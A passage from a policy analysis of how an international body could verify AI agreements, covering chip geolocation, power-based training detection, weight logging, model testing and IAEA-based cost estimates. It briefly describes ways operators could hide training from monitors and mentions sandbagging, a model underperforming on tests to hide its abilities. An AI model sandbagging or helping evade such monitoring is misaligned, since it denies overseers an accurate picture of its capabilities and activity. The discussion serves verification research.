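
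A trusted server can check a chip's location without a visit by sending it a question and timing the answer, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose answer returns within four milliseconds is at most 400 km away. A slow answer proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as potentially very effective and cheap, but exporters have yet to use it to check compliance with export controls.

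### Confirming what a site is used for

A data centre full of AI chips might be training a new model, running existing models for customers or simulating the climate. These uses can look identical from outside, and the same chips can switch between them within minutes. An agreement that limits training needs a way to tell these uses apart.

One way to detect AI training is to measure electricity use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, once per round. Power use is less regular when a model is serving customers, because their requests arrive at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that takes 20 readings a second. In its modelling, training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) produce a distinct repeating signal, while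 ordinary use doesn't.

An operator could try to hide this rhythm by giving the chips useless calculations during the pauses, though that would use electricity and computing time. Researchers have begun to study such evasion. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites measurements of the current drawn by NVIDIA H200 chips, including some taken when training was hidden within periods when the chips were supposedly serving users.

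False alarms make such monitoring more expensive as well as less reliable. If a body tested 100 sites once a day and 1% of the tests wrongly suggested forbidden training, it would have 365 false alarms a year. The fieldwork for an average IAEA visit costs about €12,000, so following up every alarm with a similar visit would cost €4.4 million a year. A 10% rate would raise this to €44 million, and operators would probably lose patience with the visits well before the body ran out of money.

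Recording network traffic gives more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a form that both sides could trust. A site has few outside connections, so this needs much less equipment than monitoring every server. The device would not record traffic between the chips inside. Baker and colleagues also consider devices placed between the chips, which would reveal more, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

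Building the checks into the chips themselves would take longer. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect these new features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI chips. Countries would also struggle to prove that the features had no secret purpose, because fully examining an advanced chip destroys it. Separate devices could be simpler and use older manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues think countries could develop and install them in as little as several months of focused work.

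### Checking a declared training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the first detailed systems for checking training runs. Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind. The system relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the weights in its memory. It also records a short code calculated from that copy, which would change if anyone altered the copy.
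2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the codes.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each saved copy. Inspectors test the claim, for example by repeating part of the run to see whether it gives the same weights.

The check works because a developer would find it very hard to invent a different training run that produces the same weights. Once inspectors trust the record, they can use it to see how much compute the developer used, what data went in and whether the run broke the rules.

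Several parts still need research. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors need a way to repeat only short sections without letting the developer cheat in the others. Small differences between machines can change the results slightly. The chips need software that saves the weights without slowing the work much, and Shavit found no simple way for that software to tell AI training from other heavy calculations. He also noted that many existing chips lack the necessary security features.

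Developers also won't give their data and models to foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose solving this with a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A developer would send its encrypted records there, the centre would perform the agreed checks, and each side would learn only whether the run followed the rules. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that keep data secret from the machine's owner while it is being processed, but nobody knows how well these would withstand an attack by a determined government.

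Companies have begun testing parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which records network traffic on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and repeats some of the calculations. It also describes a test by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Problems that are rare on one rack could also occur daily in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

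Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a country could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, they suggest using whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which need little new technology. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they are willing to talk.

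The five years have hardly begun. In August 2026 Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked full time on the technology. Milton runs Amodo and wants the British government to invest in the field, so he has a reason to stress how small it is. Interest is growing, though. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development.

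### Testing the models

Model testing is the most established of the four tasks, because AISI and CAISI already test new models. An international body would also have to prove that the model it tested is the one the developer later releases. A code calculated from the weights, like the one in Shavit's system, could show that the two are identical, but a developer that changed the model after the test would have to submit it again.

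Rival governments would also have to trust the result. A test works best when the developer hasn't seen it, but a government may suspect that another country's secret test has a second purpose, such as extracting information about the model. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues treat both problems as open.

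Tests before release do little about misuse afterwards. Shavit points out that once someone has copied a model's weights, others can run the model on ordinary hardware without inspectors noticing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) deals with unauthorised development and leaves detecting unauthorised use to future research. A body that also had to monitor use would need a much larger budget, because far more sites run models than train them.

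A treaty also needs rules that reduce the danger. A verification body could prove that a developer stayed below a compute limit, but that would help little if a smaller model could do the same harm. Baker and colleagues leave this problem to separate research.

### The published estimates

Few estimates of cost or staffing exist, and each covers only part of the job or a related one.

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
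|---|---|---|
| Shavit | about 232 inspectors | Sampling chips worldwide for large training runs |
| IFP | at least $84 million a year | A fully funded CAISI, which tests models for one country |
| Avellar and Grunewald | $450 million for fiscal 2027 | The request for the US agency that enforces all controls on exports with both civilian and military uses |
| Milton | under £15 million in total | Research on international AI verification up to August 2026 |

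The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, puts CAISI's current operating budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million Congress set aside. Avellar and Grunewald write that even $450 million would not fully meet the export agency's needs, and favour checks that private companies or accredited auditors can carry out. Harack and colleagues say the cost of their network-based system is unknown.

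Shavit's figure is the only one that describes an international inspectorate. It follows from a calculation of how many chips inspectors must check to have a 90% chance of finding one that took part in a forbidden run. With his assumptions, the formula simplifies to:

Samples per year ≈ 2.4 × (calculations that all the world's chips can do in a year ÷ calculations in the training run)

If a training run used one-thousandth of the world's yearly computing capacity, inspectors would have to sample about 2,400 chips a year. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ calculations, which gives around 232,000 samples a year. He also assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

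Inspectors also need support staff. If an AI body had the same ratio of support staff to inspectors as the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, which employs around 800 people, Shavit's 232 inspectors would imply a total staff of about 660. At the IAEA's average of €130,000 per employee, that staff would cost €86 million a year, compared with €30 million for the inspectors alone.

For the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counts, the same formula gives about 470 inspectors, or about 160 if the average chip is only as fast as an H100. A limit of 10²⁶ calculations, the level in the Illinois law, would require a tenth as many inspectors. The pace of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, and halving it would double the staff. The estimate also assumes that every chip has the logging software, which doesn't exist yet.

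### An illustration with 100 sites

The following illustrative estimate shows how the cost builds up. Several of its inputs are assumptions not based on published figures.

Public sources give no full count of large AI data centres, but the number of chips sets some limits. If all 20.2 million chips were in sites of 10,000 chips, the smallest size that satellites reliably find, there would be about 2,000 sites. At an average of 200,000 chips per site, there would be about 100. The illustration uses 100, which suits a treaty that covers only very large sites.

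The IAEA spends about €132,000 a year on each location it covers. At that rate, 100 sites would cost €13.2 million. Checking a sample of 230 chips at one site would take almost a quarter of an inspector's year at Shavit's pace, or €30,000 in pay. The rest of the €132,000 would cover travel, analysis and a second visit, but not a permanent presence or new technology.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year, € million | Running total, € million |
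|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visits and analysis | 100 sites at €132,000 | 13 | 13 |
| Resident inspectors | Two at each site on working days | 31 | 44 |
| Network recording devices | €1 million per site, replaced every five years | 20 | 64 |
| Neutral data centre | 2,000 chips at €40,000 each, including buildings, over five years | 16 | 80 |
| Model testing | A budget the size of AISI's | 70 | 150 |
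| Specialist pay | 200 of the resident inspectors at €300,000 instead of €130,000 | 34 | 184 |

Resident inspectors are expensive because each works only about 220 days a year. Keeping two inspectors at each of 100 sites on all 260 weekdays would require about 236 people.

The neutral data centre would be small compared with the sites it checks. Running continuously at the speed Shavit assumed, its 2,000 chips could do about 1.9 × 10²⁶ calculations a year, enough to repeat 1% of each of about 190 training runs of 10²⁶ calculations. The chips would achieve less in practice, but the body would probably not need to check that many runs of that size.

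AISI's £60 million is worth €70 million at average 2025 exchange rates, and IFP's estimate for CAISI comes to €74 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but each is for a body that serves one country. An international body might spend less if it accepted the national institutes' results, or more if each large country insisted on its own tests.

The total of €184 million is close to the €171.4 million that members pay for IAEA verification, but only by coincidence, since other reasonable assumptions would have given a very different total.

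### The inputs that matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Total, € million a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 184 |
| National institutes do the model testing | 114 |
| 50 sites | 152 |
| 200 specialists at €500,000 each | 224 |
| Two inspectors at each site around the clock | 283 |
| A €1,000 device on every server | 664 |
| 2,000 sites | about 1,400 |

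The number of sites and the amount of equipment at each would affect the cost most. A body that covered every site above 10 megawatts might have to inspect as many as 2,000. This upper limit assumes that every site is just above the threshold, so the true number is probably much lower. Governments would largely determine the number by choosing the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the threshold falls, since more organisations would then have enough computing power to break the agreement.

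Equipment is the least certain cost because the devices are still being designed or piloted. The 20.2 million chips would fill about 2.5 million servers with eight chips each. A €1,000 device on every server would cost €2.5 billion, or €500 million a year over five years. These servers cost hundreds of thousands of euros each, so the devices would add less than 1% to their price. Operators could buy the devices, as nuclear plants pay for their own measurements, which would move most of the cost off the body's budget but would not reduce the total.

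Paying 200 specialists €500,000 each adds €40 million to the total, much less than monitoring every server does. Recruitment may still be a problem, because the body can't run its equipment without these specialists, whatever its budget.

Checks that slow the chips down could cost more than the verification body itself. At €40,000 per chip, including buildings, 20.2 million chips are worth about €800 billion. If checks took up 1% of the chips' working time, the owners would lose the use of about €8 billion of equipment, or €1.6 billion a year over five years. Developers would therefore have a strong interest in checks that use very little computing time, even if the body had to spend more on inspectors.

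## Does the size of the nuclear system show how much AI oversight is enough?

An international AI inspectorate could cost less than nuclear safeguards or several times as much, depending on what governments asked it to check. Anyone who treats the nuclear budgets as a target for AI therefore needs an argument for doing so. In full, it would run like this:

1. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both threaten catastrophe.
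2. Governments have settled on a yearly sum for checking nuclear promises, about $190 million for IAEA verification and $147 million for the CTBTO.
3. That sum is roughly what the nuclear task requires.
4. Checking AI requires at least as much.
5. Governments spend much less than that on AI oversight.
6. Their AI oversight is therefore inadequate.

A quicker version would leave out points 3 and 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

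### Who has argued this way

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that the size of the nuclear system shows how much AI oversight is enough. Most people who call for "an IAEA for AI" want to copy the Agency's powers and say little about its budget. Accascina, for example, points out that countries without nuclear programmes get assurance from an inspection system that none of them could have built alone. That is a reason for countries to share the cost of AI testing, but it doesn't show how much they should spend.

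Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, comes closest to answering this question. Curl, then a Harvard law student, grouped 20 international organisations by function and used their budgets to estimate the cost of an AI equivalent. The budgets range from $10 million a year for the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station. For a body that enforces standards, as the IAEA does, he suggests $50 million to $500 million. The IAEA's verification budget falls inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include a body with a third of that budget or two and a half times as much. Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies", and he estimates what a new body would cost, not whether governments spend enough now.

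*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost about the same as IAEA verification or less. It uses the IAEA's costs to show that inspection is affordable, whereas people who argue from nuclear budgets treat those costs as the minimum for AI oversight.

Politicians usually compare AI institutes with each other. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that the Australian senator David Pocock asked why his country's institute gets less than those in Britain and Canada. Australia's institute gets A$29.9 million over four years, only A$3.5 million of it this year. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compared the American institute's funding with that of institutes in other countries and noted that the US invests far more in AI than any of those countries.

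### Do equal dangers need equal budgets?

Many people in industry and government liken AI to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and CIA director John Ratcliffe has pointed to the IAEA as a comparison, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*. The Romanian article summarises a Foreign Affairs analysis that rejects the bomb as a model for governing AI, partly because the world has not yet had an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the lack of international agreement on AI's risks as a common criticism of the analogy.

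Even if AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the right budgets may differ, because they depend on how much checking reduces the danger. Suppose either of two disasters would cause $1 trillion of harm. For the first, $100 million of checking lowers the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion. Another $100 million lowers it by only 0.005 points, worth $50 million, so the government should stop at the first $100 million. For the second, the available checks are poor, and even the first $100 million lowers the chance by only 0.005 points, so the government should spend little on checking and look for better methods.

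A treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, and some of them could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, but the treaty has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. If it were the benchmark instead of the nuclear system, governments would already seem to be overspending on AI oversight.

### What the nuclear budgets measure

The IAEA's budget is what its members could agree to pay. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2024–2025*, the secretariat kept the regular budget at zero real growth despite "increasing demand" for the IAEA's services.

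The budget also leaves little room for emergencies. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Agency staffed its emergency centre around the clock for 54 days and diverted about 200 people from other work. *Sustaining the nuclear watchdog with a grand budgetary bargain* (Findlay, 2016) reports that Fukushima work used up all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget and that the Agency had to transfer more from other programmes. That money wasn't for verification, but the same members negotiate the verification budget.

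CAISI's funding is an even worse guide to what its work needs. Transformer reports that the bill that would put CAISI into law authorises $20 million a year because that is the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and a House rule stops such bills from exceeding it.

Supporters of the nuclear benchmark can reply that governments must think nuclear verification is worth at least what they pay, because they have kept funding it for decades, through changes of leadership and several financial crises, when they could have let it decline. Supporters can also cite *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which responds to claims that the IAEA has failed by noting that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations.

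This reply shows that governments can sustain a budget of this size, but not that the budget is enough. The record is hard to credit to the inspectors alone, since alliances and deterrence also gave countries reasons not to build bombs. According to the analysis Digi24 summarises, the nuclear comparison can also make the control of nuclear weapons look more successful than it was.

If $190 million is too little for nuclear verification, a smaller sum for AI is even less adequate, provided that AI is at least as expensive to check. Nuclear underfunding therefore supports spending more on AI only if that condition holds.

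The claim that AI spending is far lower is also becoming less certain. The ministry's earlier plan gave Britain's AISI £60 million a year, or 42% of the regular IAEA verification budget. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is unclear how many years the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year, about 69% of the IAEA verification budget. If it all came in one year, AISI would have £180 million, more than members pay for IAEA verification.

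The increase came two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The IAEA's 2003 increase also followed alarm, over North Korea and Iran. These increases show when governments are willing to pay more, but not how much money the work needs.

### Why AI may need more

AI models change faster than public budgets. The American budget request for fiscal 2027 came before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models that IFP says marked a significant jump in cyberattack ability. If Congress approves the money, CAISI will start to receive it only after both models have been in use for months. The IAEA can plan further ahead because the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes between budgets.

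The IAEA also has a measure, the significant quantity, that it can use to work out how much checking is enough and how much staff time that takes. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four cans to get a significant quantity. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those four, inspectors must check about 438 cans at random. At ten minutes per can, that is 73 hours, or about nine working days for one inspector.

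Governments have not agreed on any such quantity for AI. Illinois uses 10²⁶ training calculations to decide which developers its law covers, but that measures how much computing went into a model and is a poor guide to what the model can do. An institute can always run one more test, and it has no rule for when to stop. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect, but testing what an AI system can do requires testers as capable as the system.

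That goes too far for some tests, since a tester can see that a model has taken over a simulated network without being able to do it as quickly. The claim is more convincing for tests that look for the most a model can do. According to IFP, testers have to experiment with the tools and instructions they give a model to bring out its full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a task or found a loophole. AI companies want to hire the people who are good at this.

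IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee at CAISI, including overheads, compared with about $147,000 for the average IAEA employee. At $350,000 each, IFP's $84 million budget for CAISI implies a staff of roughly 185. Pay is a bigger risk to the budget than compute, because doubling the cost per person would add about $65 million, while doubling the compute budget would add only about $6 million.

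Institutes may still need more compute than they can afford. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in AI model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association techUK. The companies' contribution may be worth twice the government's, and the lab would have to replace it if they withdrew. The credits probably cost the companies less to provide than their list price.

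### Why it may need less

The IAEA covers about 1,400 locations, while Curl counts around 40 companies with the resources to build the most capable models. An AI body could concentrate on those companies, and large data centres are hard to hide. However, Curl warns that rules for such a small group might protect its members from competition by making it harder for new companies to enter.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* bases its cost estimate on such facts. The IAEA made 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and the paper presumes that there are far fewer data centres with advanced AI chips. The same number of inspections would allow 29 visits a year to each of 100 sites, or one or two to each of 2,000. So the number of large sites could grow a great deal before an AI inspectorate had to make more visits than the IAEA does. But the calculation covers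 only chip inspections, and leaves out model testing and most of the cost of developing tools that don't exist yet.

An institute can also use one test suite on many models. If a suite costs $5 million to build and $100,000 to run on each model, testing ten models costs $600,000 each and testing 50 costs $200,000 each. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, so an institute could build them first and then move its engineers to running them. That lifespan seems optimistic for hacking tests, since Mythos Preview has already completed AISI's hardest attack simulation. If a suite lasts only a year and is used on about ten models in that time, the cost per model stays close to $600,000.

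Most of the reasons to expect lower costs concern finding and visiting sites, while most of the reasons to expect higher costs concern testing models, so a body that mainly counts chips could be cheaper than the IAEA. For model testing, the best evidence is two estimates for a single national institute. IFP estimates $84 million a year for CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre with its own high-security computing facilities, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Including set-up, that averages $98 million to $210 million a year over five years.

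Most of this range is below the $190 million for IAEA verification, so the claim that AI oversight must cost at least that much is weak for one country's institute. It would be stronger for a body that also had to verify a treaty.

### Law first or institute first

The IAEA's capacity grew with its legal duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that its first safeguards rules, from the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT then gave the Agency far more to check and a reason to ask for money, since members could dispute the amount but not whether the work was required.

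The CTBTO and most AI institutes, by contrast, were built up before binding rules were in force. The CTBTO has built nearly its whole network for a treaty that isn't in force, and CAISI still has no law defining its job. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the president's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks agencies to create a framework in which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days, but it expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

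A budget is easier to work out when the law comes first, because the law sets what has to happen and how often. But the duties may begin before the staff are in place. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days for each review and could extend that by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

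An agency with too few staff would therefore let models through without review. Suppose ten developers each submit six models or major updates a year, and each review takes ten people 21 working days. The 60 reviews would take 12,600 person-days, a year's work for about 57 people, and cost $20 million at IFP's rate. But if 15 reviews fell in the same month, the agency would need 150 people. Congress would have to fund enough staff for the busiest month or give the agency more time.

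Building capacity first avoids this problem and lets the institute learn what rules might be practical. But it also exposes the institute to the kind of dispute that the CTBTO's members have over maintaining their stations, and an AI test can become outdated much sooner than a seismometer. Experienced staff and methods for testing models are sensible to fund now because they are useful with or without a law. Resident inspectors and equipment for particular data centres can wait for an agreement that gives them access, just as the CTBTO's inspectors have to wait for the treaty to enter into force.

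Even so, some research has to start early. If verification tools take five years to develop, governments that wait for a treaty before starting won't be able to check compliance with its rules for the first five years.

Money can't replace legal powers in either case. Safeguards agreements oblige states to let IAEA inspectors in, but no one has to act on CAISI's findings, and Transformer doubts that even a budget the size of AISI's would give CAISI the authority it needs.

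### Three ways to set a target

To decide how much to spend on AI oversight, governments could match an existing body's budget, spend an amount equal to a fixed share of what the industry invests, or add up the cost of the tasks they want done. The table applies these three methods to the United States.

| Method | Basis | Target a year |
|---|---|---|
| Match a body | IAEA verification, regular budget | $190 million |
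| Match a body | AISI, before the October increase | $79 million |
| Match a body | AISI's share of its government's budget, as IFP calculates it | $850 million |
| Share of industry investment | The IAEA's rate, about $2,700 per million dollars | about $2.0 billion |
| Share of industry investment | The OPCW's rate, $300 to $450 per million dollars | $220 million to $330 million |
| Add up tasks | IFP, limited centre | $26 million |
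| Add up tasks | IFP, fully equipped centre | $84 million |
| Add up tasks | Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million, plus set-up |

The highest target is more than 75 times the lowest, and all of them exceed the $10 million that Congress set aside for CAISI. IFP counts $15 million for fiscal 2026 because the centre also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, so it no longer adds to the centre's funding.

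**Matching a reference body's budget** is quick and easy for voters to understand. It works best between institutes that do the same job, such as CAISI and AISI. But the answer depends largely on which body is chosen. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares CAISI with the US agency that crash-tests cars. That agency has more than $1 billion a year, though most of it goes to grants for road safety in the states.

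The choice of measure matters too. IFP's $850 million is what the United States would spend if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI as Britain does. A rough check gives about $350 million, because AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of the roughly £1.3 trillion the British government spends, and American federal spending is some $7 trillion. IFP probably defined one of the budgets differently.

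Matching other countries' budgets can also become circular. If Australia copies Britain and the United States copies both, all three may end up with a figure that a British minister agreed to in a budget negotiation.

Setting the oversight budget as **a share of industry spending** lets oversight grow with the industry, which matters when investment rises by 77% in a year. It is also a natural way to decide who pays. Curl suggests basing dues for an AI organisation on a measure of how much each member benefits, as the International Maritime Organization bases its dues on the size of each country's merchant fleet. He also proposes charging companies for audits, which would raise some $9 million a year if 45 companies each paid about $200,000.

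A total budget set in proportion to AI investment wouldn't track the amount of oversight work. A company that builds ten data centres to serve more customers may not release any more models, yet the target would rise. At the IAEA's rate, the American target would have gone from $1.1 billion in 2025 to $2.0 billion in 2026, and no institute could hire that fast. If investment collapsed, the target would fall too, although the dangerous models would still exist. The IAEA's rate also reflects decades of accumulated nuclear material, which has no close equivalent in AI.

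**Adding up tasks** means estimating the cost of each part of an institute's job. IFP lists what the administration has told CAISI to do and estimates the staff each part needs. It puts the cost at $24.6 million for building tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring and testing models, $10.2 million for publishing results and working with industry and foreign bodies, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. Support staff, outside contracts, compute and other overheads bring the total to $84 million. Anyone who thinks CAISI shouldn't work on international standards can remove that part and see how much the total falls.

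The method's result depends on who writes the list. IFP and the Federation of American Scientists both want a stronger CAISI, so their similar figures are less independent than they look. IFP also checked its staffing figure against AISI's, so its estimate still involves comparison with a reference body. A list can also leave out a costly item. The federation's list includes secure computing facilities, which may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. A list written today also can't include dangers that nobody has noticed yet, so an institute needs some uncommitted money and a new estimate every year or two.

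Even so, adding up tasks is the best of the three ways to set a budget, because people can challenge each assumption. Jay Obernolte withdrew his proposal of $100 million a year for CAISI when nobody could say how much the centre needed, and adding up tasks can also answer that objection. His figure is slightly above IFP's estimate and well within the federation's range.
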